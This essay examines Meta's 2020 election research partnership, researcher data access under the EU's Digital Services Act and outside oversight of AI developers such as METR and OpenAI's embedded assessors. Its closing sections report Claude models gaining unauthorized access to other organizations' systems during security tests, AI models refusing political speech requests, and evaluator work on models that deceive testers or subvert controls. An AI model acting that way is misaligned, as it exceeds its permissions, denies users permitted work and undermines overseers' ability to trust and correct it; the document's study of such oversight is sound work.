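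A leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the January 6 attack describes 12 of these measures. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, explains how some of them worked. For example, if Facebook's software was 60% confident that a post was hate speech, Facebook cut the post's distribution by 60%. The company also pushed down posts with keywords about voter fraud and posts from low-quality news publishers. It switched off many of these measures after the election, some by 30 November, and brought them back after January 6.

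To see how such changes can make a harmful algorithm look harmless, suppose that the normal algorithm shows people 60 inflammatory posts a week and a chronological feed shows them 30. Suppose also that each extra post makes a person 0.1 points more hostile to the other party, and that the experiment can detect only effects of 2 points or more. With these invented numbers, emergency measures that remove 20 of the algorithm's inflammatory posts would change the result completely:

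| | Normal algorithm | Algorithm with emergency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory posts in the control group's feed | 60 | 40 |
| Inflammatory posts in the chronological feed | 30 | 30 |
| Difference | 30 | 10 |
| Effect on hostility | 3 points | 1 point |
| What the researchers would report | An effect | No detectable effect |

The researchers would have correctly measured the effect of an unusually clean algorithm, but readers would mistake it for the effect of the normal one.

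The same kind of change makes the algorithm look better than usual on untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues checked this against the links dataset Facebook had built for Social Science One and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

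If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the control group's was about 59, a 41% advantage for the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues found a 24% drop in the control group's share, covering the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused that drop, a rough calculation puts the group's normal share at about 68 and the algorithm's advantage at 32%. If the measures had lowered the share by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal share would have been about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76) and the advantage 22%.

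This assumes that the measures didn't affect the chronological feed and that the two teams' definitions of "untrustworthy" are comparable, which is only loosely true. The normal algorithm probably still showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed would have, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

Jackson writes that the researchers stood by their process and results, and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. In the original paper, they had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might produce different results. Meta told Science that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to Australia's ADM+S Centre. If that is right, the researchers should have told their readers, who needed to know what the control group saw to judge the comparison properly. Alongside the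 letter, Science ran an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The emergency measures can't explain all the results, though. People who left Facebook or Instagram in the six weeks before the election showed no significant change in polarization either, and most of that period came before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found. But that experiment may not have had a normal comparison group for the whole six weeks. Another of the project's papers, which Iyer summarizes, found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Meta was introducing the measures.

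The findings are therefore a sound description of what happened to these users in late 2020, but a much less reliable guide to what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary year. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 measures were in force or what they did, so outside researchers can't correct for them properly.

### Wagner's verdict on the agenda

In a report that Science published with the papers, Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". But he concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission", meaning they were free only within limits Meta had set.

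Wagner thought researchers needed some funding from outside the company, access to raw data, a way to learn how the platform worked, and a say in which work came first. Meta paid for the studies, and the academics never had the raw data. They learned a great deal about the platform, but only by asking the right questions. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

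The academics working on one of the Science papers asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After Science accepted the paper, one of them said it was a pity they hadn't had the data. A Meta researcher replied that it would have been possible, since another of the project's teams was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

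The order of the papers raised a similar doubt. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Wagner said, in an article reproduced in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, that this could look like an attempt to make a "big splash" that would weaken the case for regulation. There was also an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to place in leading journals, and the academics agreed to the order. The team could have started with a broad description of what people see on Facebook, but that would have taken much longer.

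Meta's refusal to test new designs probably mattered more than the order of publication. The project could show that several simple changes to the existing feed didn't reduce polarization, but it had no way to find a change that did. Outside researchers later ran a test of this kind on X without the company's cooperation. They moved posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down in people's feeds, and this changed affective polarization. In a response, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) wrote that experiments on platform features generally need the platform's help, which companies rarely give. The X result suggests that the academics were right to want to test new designs, though it doesn't prove that the same approach would have worked on Facebook in 2020.

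The academics were free to decide how to analyze the data and what to write, but not which questions to ask. Wagner found no evidence that Meta had altered a result, and Meta had little need to do so because it could reject an experiment before it began.

### Who got the headline

Clegg (2023) gave Meta's view of the first four papers in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He said they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", or that they have meaningful effects on political attitudes. He acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled, and that one paper had found considerable political separation in the news people saw.

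Clegg's sentence denies both that Facebook "alone" caused American polarization and that its features have meaningful effects. The first denial is easy, because polarization began decades before social media and almost nobody thinks Facebook alone caused it. The second is a much stronger claim, and three-month experiments on existing users can't support it. Stroud told the Wall Street Journal that Clegg's statement was "not the statement we would make", and Wagner agreed that Clegg had gone beyond the evidence. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* adds that Meta itself published an article in May 2020 about its work to address "factors that can contribute to polarization".

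Science overstated the results in the other direction. It titled its package of papers "Wired to Split" and rejected a request from Meta and the academics to add a question mark, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. A journal staff member wrote to Meta that the research suggested its algorithms were "an important part of what is keeping people divided". Two months later, Messing's letter showed that the evidence for that claim was also weaker than it sounded.

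The academics had expected a fight over publicity, so they hired their own press team and refused to let Meta's press office help them describe the findings. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly and the company waited. But the academics could control only their own statements, and Meta had a much larger audience.

Politico's headline was "New studies: Facebook doesn't make people more partisan", which the papers did not show. Other outlets were more careful. Klepper (2023) fairly summarized the findings for the Associated Press, writing that solving these problems was not as simple as adjusting the platforms' software. Overall, the coverage helped Meta. Wagner thought it would have little effect on journalists and politicians, who already distrusted the company, but might influence people who only noticed a headline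 saying independent researchers had cleared Facebook. He has a point about the word "independent", which Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, counted 18 times in Meta's press release.

Nobody has shown that the coverage changed a law or a regulator's decision. Still, $20 million is a small sum for Meta, and it paid for careful studies in leading journals that the company could cite. Jackson wrote that Meta was still citing them in October 2024 as evidence that it has less influence on politics than many people assume. Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election.

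## Access and appeal by legal right instead of company permission

Michael Wagner complained that the academics in the election studies could examine only what Meta allowed. Researchers can avoid this by collecting data without asking the company, or by relying on a law that obliges the company to supply it. A team at New York University tried the first approach in 2020, and Facebook disabled the team's accounts.

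### The Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, wanted to know which political ads Facebook showed and to whom. Facebook kept a public archive of political ads, but it included little about how advertisers chose their targets and held only ads Facebook had recognized as political. So for their project, the Ad Observatory, they asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads in their feeds, along with Facebook's short explanation of why they were seeing each one. Thousands of people installed it.

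In October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop. The team carried on, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension broke its rules against scraping (automated copying) and collected information about people who had never agreed to take part. It also cited the privacy program required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.

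Facebook had some reason to be wary, because the Cambridge Analytica data had also come from an academic's app and included people who never used it. But the people outside the study whose names the extension collected were mainly advertisers, who had paid Facebook to show their ads. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reviewed the code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. Two days after the ban, the commission's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook then conceded that the settlement hadn't forced it to ban the team.

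Facebook had offered the researchers its own ad-targeting data, but this couldn't replace the extension. A company's list of political ads leaves out any that the company failed to recognize, and the team was looking for those ads.

The extension kept working because it ran in volunteers' own browsers, but the ban ended the team's access to Facebook's ad archive and to CrowdTangle, the company's tool for tracking public posts. Ten days later AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, announced that it had ended a similar project on Instagram for fear that Facebook would sue. In 2023, X sued a campaign group over its research. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, but legal fees can bankrupt a small organization even if it wins.

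Research done without the platform's consent also has scientific limits. Volunteers aren't a random sample, a browser extension on a computer misses what people see in phone apps, and neither source shows why the platform's software chose a particular post.

### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed almost in real time which posts from public pages and groups were getting the most reactions, and let many journalists and academics use it for free. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose used it to publish daily lists of the top-performing links on Facebook, which right-wing American commentators often dominated. Facebook executives objected that reactions are not the same as views. In August 2021 the company began publishing its own report on the most widely viewed posts, and that report later exposed the error in its link data.

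Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, twelve weeks before the US presidential election. It said the tool gave an incomplete picture of what people saw, and that it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which would also help it meet new legal duties to share data. Meta was right that the picture was incomplete, but that was a better reason to add view counts to CrowdTangle than to close it in an election year.

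The Content Library includes view counts and comments, and researchers can search a wide range of public posts on Facebook and Instagram. But they have to apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan, and Meta designed the programming interface for use inside a secure system that doesn't let them freely export what they find. At launch, the rules also excluded most commercial news organizations. The data is better, but fewer people can use it, and reporters lost a tool that had let them catch false stories while they were still spreading.

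Twitter, now X, also ended free data access for academics in 2023, as Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. She wrote soon after Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to new protections for American teenagers, and asked who could independently check whether they worked. Boutopoulou was the lead author for a British taskforce that spent a year studying access to social media data. The taskforce found in its final report that researchers still faced "significant barriers" to the data they needed, according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

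### How a vetted researcher gets data

Article 40 of the EU's DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. For public data, researchers apply to the platform itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data (European Commission, 2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the largest platforms' duties under Article 40.

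Data that isn't public, such as how a ranking system scored a post, requires a longer procedure:

1. The researcher works out what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, considers them superficial so far, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Applicants partly have to guess what a company holds.
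2. The researcher applies through an EU portal to a national regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the Irish regulator's requirements. Applicants need a research organization behind them, a data protection plan and a project on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For Meta this is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere can apply to their own regulator, which forwards the application, as Mondaq describes.
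4. If the regulator approves, it vets the researcher and sends the platform a formal request for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
6. The researcher gets the data, possibly only within a secure system, and must publish the results free of charge. The regulator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

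Gary King and Nathaniel Persily's commission acted as a trusted intermediary between Facebook and academics, but it could only complain when Facebook didn't deliver data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a public authority vets researchers, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the law. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $10 billion, or roughly 35 times what the company committed to the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and 2022.

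Vetted researchers still wouldn't have everything the election team had, because the law gives them data but doesn't oblige a platform to run an experiment for them. Academics have asked for the results of the tests that platforms constantly run on their own users, and those results could be a partial substitute. The data would also still come from the company. If Meta left out half its users again, a regulator could punish it only after someone noticed the omission.

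None of this had been used by the autumn of 2026. The procedure opened in October 2025, almost three years after the DSA became law, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and none had obtained data. A Commission official told her publication, MLex, that the process was improving. In mid-September Weller said regulators still hadn't approved any requests, despite several rounds of questions with applicants. When Facebook took 20 months to give Social Science One its full dataset, critics accused it of bad faith. The DSA's delays so far show that access can start slowly even when a company isn't trying to hide something.

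### Enforcement against X and Meta

The law has already had some effect on researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X had failed to give researchers access, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X then proposed to screen applications faster, provide the data for free and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts. The last change would help research done without a platform's consent by removing one of the grounds Facebook used against the Ad Observatory, but it might not protect an extension that copies ads from someone's personal feed.

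The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out. An independent auditor will check the changes, but according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), a board of national regulators had judged the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. It is not yet known whether researchers will get what X promised.

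Meta's case is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that the DSA made openness to scrutiny "a duty, not a choice". EUbusiness reported that the companies' procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta told DW that it disagreed with any suggestion of a breach and had already changed its data access tools.

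This part of the case was still open more than a year later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission was also still investigating whether outsiders had an effective way to monitor elections in real time, and had not received sufficiently solid commitments from Meta on this. The Commission had raised that question before CrowdTangle closed.

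Meta settled another part of the case on 30 November 2026. It agreed to let people in the EU report illegal posts in two clicks, down from the 11 to 20 the Commission had counted. Users who challenge a removal or a ban will be able to explain their case and attach up to three files. The Oversight Board had also pressed Meta to give users more say in appeals, but this commitment is legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry it out.

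Three days later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertising nor done enough to reduce it, and that millions of deceptive ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Board had said nothing about the subject in 2025. The Commission could demand documents and can fine Meta if it confirms the finding, but it opened its investigation in April 2024 and had not reached a final decision more than two and a half years later.

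With a legal right of access, researchers no longer depend on the company's goodwill, but they do depend on a regulator to act quickly and withstand pressure. American politicians have attacked the DSA fiercely, and the European Commission could let a case stall to avoid a quarrel with Washington, much as Meta let a recommendation stall.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Article 21 of the DSA also gives users in the EU the right to take a dispute over a platform's decision about a post or an account to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. Of the several such bodies, Appeals Centre Europe has the closest ties to the Oversight Board. It is based in Dublin and began accepting disputes in November 2024.

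A 2023 change widening the Oversight Board Trust's purpose allowed it to give the Centre a start-up grant of €15 million. Thomas Hughes, the first director of the Board's staff, became the Centre's chief executive. At launch, the Centre planned to charge platforms €95 a case and users €5, refundable if the user won. Users now pay nothing. The DSA makes platforms pay the fees when a user wins, so the Centre doesn't have to ask Meta for a new contribution every few years. But at €95 each, its 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026 would bring in just under €1 million, so it probably still depended heavily on the grant, which originally came from Meta's money.

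Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers that year. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope. Its 10,285 decisions break down like this:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Ruled for the user by default, because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

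Users won 88% of cases if defaults are counted, but that figure doesn't measure how well platforms moderate, because nobody looked at the content in most of those cases. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases where somebody did. That isn't a general error rate either, because it covers only disputes that people cared enough about to pursue.

The Centre has a financial reason to please users, who can take their disputes to a rival body, but its results don't suggest that it simply sides with users. It upheld platforms' decisions in about two-thirds of the account bans it could review, and in 69% of cases where a user wanted alleged misinformation removed.

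It can also handle far more cases than the Oversight Board, which issued 65 decisions in 2024. But it has a narrower job, which is to check whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. Its decisions don't include general policy advice. Users banned from Facebook or Instagram can't appeal to the Board, but in the EU they have a right to an outside review. The reviewer has little power to get evidence, however. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about banned Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent it the relevant content in fewer than 100.

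The Centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Regulators, platforms and the appeal bodies are discussing common standards, which may help.

The DSA requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith, but the bodies' decisions aren't binding and they can't impose a settlement. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026 after the Centre ruled that it met the rules on nudity. After a Champions League football match that month, the Centre reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. It found that Meta should remove all of them, but several stayed up. Of the more than 1,000 disputes that the Centre had reviewed for three civil society groups, it knew of only "a handful" in which a platform had carried out its decision.

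Meta has obeyed every ruling of a Board that it created voluntarily, yet it can ignore a body that exists by law. Part of the reason Meta obeys the Board is that carrying out 65 decisions a year costs little and draws favorable attention. Carrying out thousands of decisions from Dublin would mean running a second moderation system to somebody else's standard. European legislators could have made those decisions binding unless a platform challenged them in court, but did not.

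### Did the funded bodies delay regulation?

Early critics of the Board feared that it would make legislators feel less urgency. The dates give this limited support:

| Period | European Union | United States | Bodies that Facebook set up or funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | New rules require outside redress for users of video platforms | Senators propose disclosure rules for online political ads, which don't pass | Facebook announces the Board and Social Science One |
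| 2020 | The Commission proposes the DSA in December | No major platform law | The Board takes its first appeals in October |
| 2021–2022 | The DSA becomes law in October 2022 | Senators introduce a bill on researchers' access, which lapses | The Board rules on Trump, and Meta adds $150 million |
| 2023–2024 | The DSA takes effect | Senators reintroduce the bill, which lapses again | The first election studies appear |
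| 2025 | The procedure for non-public data opens | Congress requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent | Meta rewrites its hate speech rules without the Board |

The EU proposed the Digital Services Act two months after the Board opened and adopted it 22 months after that. The General Data Protection Regulation, another large and heavily lobbied technology law, had taken more than four years. So the Board didn't stop the EU from legislating, and there is little sign that it delayed the law.

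Congress did much less, but it had many reasons besides the Board. The First Amendment restricts what it can require of platforms. Many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more content, while many Republicans wanted them to remove less. Facebook also spent about $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021, close to what it had budgeted for the Board each year, and lobbyists can ask legislators to remove a particular clause. Congress didn't regulate moderation at YouTube or TikTok either, and neither had an equivalent of the Board.

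To show that the Board caused delay, its critics would need to know what legislators would have done without it. That can't be observed directly, but letters or committee records might show that particular legislators dropped a bill because they thought the Board had dealt with the problem. Critics could also compare bills on moderation and appeals, which the Board could plausibly have made seem unnecessary, with bills on subjects outside its remit. If the Board caused delay, the first group should have done worse. By the end of 2024, however, Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law or the main antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the same lobbyists opposed all of these bills.

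The Board might instead have weakened laws without delaying them. Legislators who had seen a company volunteer for outside review may have been more comfortable with appeal bodies that can't compel anyone. This is harder to rule out because the dates wouldn't show it. Testing it would require drafts and lobbying papers from the DSA negotiations, and critics have yet to produce any that show the Board had this effect.

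### Whether the law copied them

European legislators didn't need to borrow the idea behind Article 21 from voluntary bodies like the Oversight Board, though the Board may have made it more familiar. The EU's rules on video platforms, which already called for outside redress, are dated 14 November 2018, the day before Zuckerberg announced his plan for an independent appeal body. European consumer law had also long encouraged people to settle disputes with businesses out of court.

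The connection is more convincing for data access, where the voluntary partnership was useful largely because it went wrong. Social Science One and Article 40 both put a gatekeeper between the company and the academics, limit the subjects of research and require disclosure of who funded the research. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* says that access used to depend on voluntary initiatives, which limited what outsiders could study. It doesn't name Social Science One, so the two schemes could also be similar because anyone designing one faces the same problems with privacy and trade secrets.

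In the United States, Persily spent two years trying to get data from Facebook by agreement, then drafted a proposal to make platforms share it. The main difference was that the company would not be able to refuse. The proposal became the basis for a bill that senators introduced in December 2021. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed research projects, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced access.

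## What the platform record implies for AI developers

AI companies had invited outsiders to review them before the Oversight Board existed. In July 2016 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, asked nine public figures, among them the editor of The Lancet, to review its health work. DeepMind had drawn criticism for obtaining the records of 1.6 million hospital patients for an app that warned of kidney injury. It paid for the panel's work, and the reviewers commissioned outside experts and published an annual report. In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind on how it would make money and warned that it could gain monopoly power. That November, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and the panel ended. Two days after Google's announcement, Zuckerberg announced his plan for an independent appeal body.

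Google tried again on 26 March 2019, when it named eight outsiders to a council on AI ethics. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google could ignore its advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google canceled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

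Both bodies ended because Google could close them with almost no consequences, one during a reorganization and the other to escape an argument, not because they were too soft on Google. Facebook set up the Oversight Board's trust six months after the council collapsed. Despite the trust's flaws, Meta could not have shut the Board in nine days, as Google did with the council.

### The Oversight Board looks for AI clients

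When Meta added to the Board's funding in May 2026, Carozza wrote that the Board would share its lessons with AI developers. Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), set out those lessons that July in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They call for bodies that can bind a company on specific decisions, judge it by standards it can't change for convenience, and publish their reasons. At a minimum, they want irrevocable funding, a defined remit, and members from around the world who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause.

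Most of this list describes what the Board already has. It omits guaranteed further funding and a right to the company's records, which are what the Board most obviously lacks. An AI developer could satisfy every item and still refuse to tell its overseers how its models behaved during training.

The Board has also tested AI models itself, prompting ten from OpenAI, Meta, Google and others to write politically critical material. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of such requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about more permissive ones. The Board didn't need any company's permission to run this test, but it would probably need inside access to find out whether the refusals came from the training data, a deliberate rule or legal caution.

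No other company has publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. AI developers have instead turned to specialists who test models. This lets them avoid a body that can bind them, but it is also reasonable, because a retired judge who can tell whether a cartoon breaks a rule probably can't tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

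### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be.

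METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive material. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

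METR is less financially dependent on Anthropic than the Board is on Meta. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its first assessment under high access, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms.

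Social ties, like money, can make an evaluator hesitate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would struggle to meet that standard. The standard is strict, and few people know how to test the most advanced models, so almost any competent evaluator will have friends at the companies, but those friendships can still influence its judgment.

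The first assessment appeared on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

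METR could still reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table resembles the Board's list of questions about Trump that Facebook refused to answer, except that METR had seen the withheld evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts can't offer a better one without seeing that evidence.

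Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The November study examined how fast one company was improving its models, which its competitors would want to know. Deeper access may often give an evaluator better evidence but less freedom to publish it.

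METR's involvement also had an unplanned benefit. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Similarly, while collecting data to respond to the Board, Facebook had discovered that its statement about Trump's newsworthiness allowance was false. A company may look more carefully when it has to hand over its records to somebody else.

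### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four outside organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
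- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the four assessors, confirms this about its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it describes its access as not comparable to an employee's.

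Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing resources and office space. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material. It can ask for redactions before publication, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

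The ban on internal models could matter a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, might interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo's own pilot does cover internal use, and Apollo plans to publish a report on it. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. It can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

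Even so, the terms have improved quickly. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Apollo says that under the new agreement, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Meta never gave the Oversight Board's staff comparable access to its systems.

### A research fund without access

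The AI Safety Fund supports outside researchers without bringing them into a company. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it with several philanthropic donors in October 2023. It started with just over $10 million, about half of what Meta spent on the 2020 election studies. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, later took over.

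This funding arrangement is roughly the reverse of Social Science One, in which foundations supplied the money and Facebook supplied the data. AI developers supply much of the money, but a grant doesn't entitle researchers to see the companies' internal records. Researchers can do useful work by studying published models and developing better tests, but they can't check what a developer says about its own safeguards.

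| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors, with free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing | AI companies and philanthropists |
| Who sets the scope | METR plans its work within the access Anthropic grants | OpenAI agrees a scope with each and rules on requests for more | The companies' industry body chooses the grant topics |
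| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | Grants bring little confidential material to redact |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | OpenAI, by not renewing short pilots | The donors, by not adding money |

None of these outsiders can order a developer to do anything. The Board can at least make Meta restore a post, and Meta must respond publicly to its recommendations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that evaluators' work "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's real decisions.

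OpenAI comes closest to attaching a consequence to an outside group's findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls the company. The committee can hold back a model's release, so an alarming result would reach people with the power to act on it, though the public would have to trust them to use that power.

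### METR's October review as a test case

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on dangers from its models. In one section, it argued that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

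Their terms predated METR's new access and were considerably worse. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact anything they wrote, but did neither. They changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

They agreed that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

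This was useful in a way the Board seldom managed. People who had read only the public report learned, from somebody who had seen both versions, that it gave too favorable an impression of the monitoring. They also learned that their safety depended mostly on a weakness in the models that further development would remove. But they couldn't examine the examples for themselves.

METR criticized the company's reasoning without rejecting its conclusion, a pattern that someone who accepts Douek's account of the Oversight Board might recognize. METR had done the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on AI automating research (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because other evidence suggested that the model was not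 capable enough.

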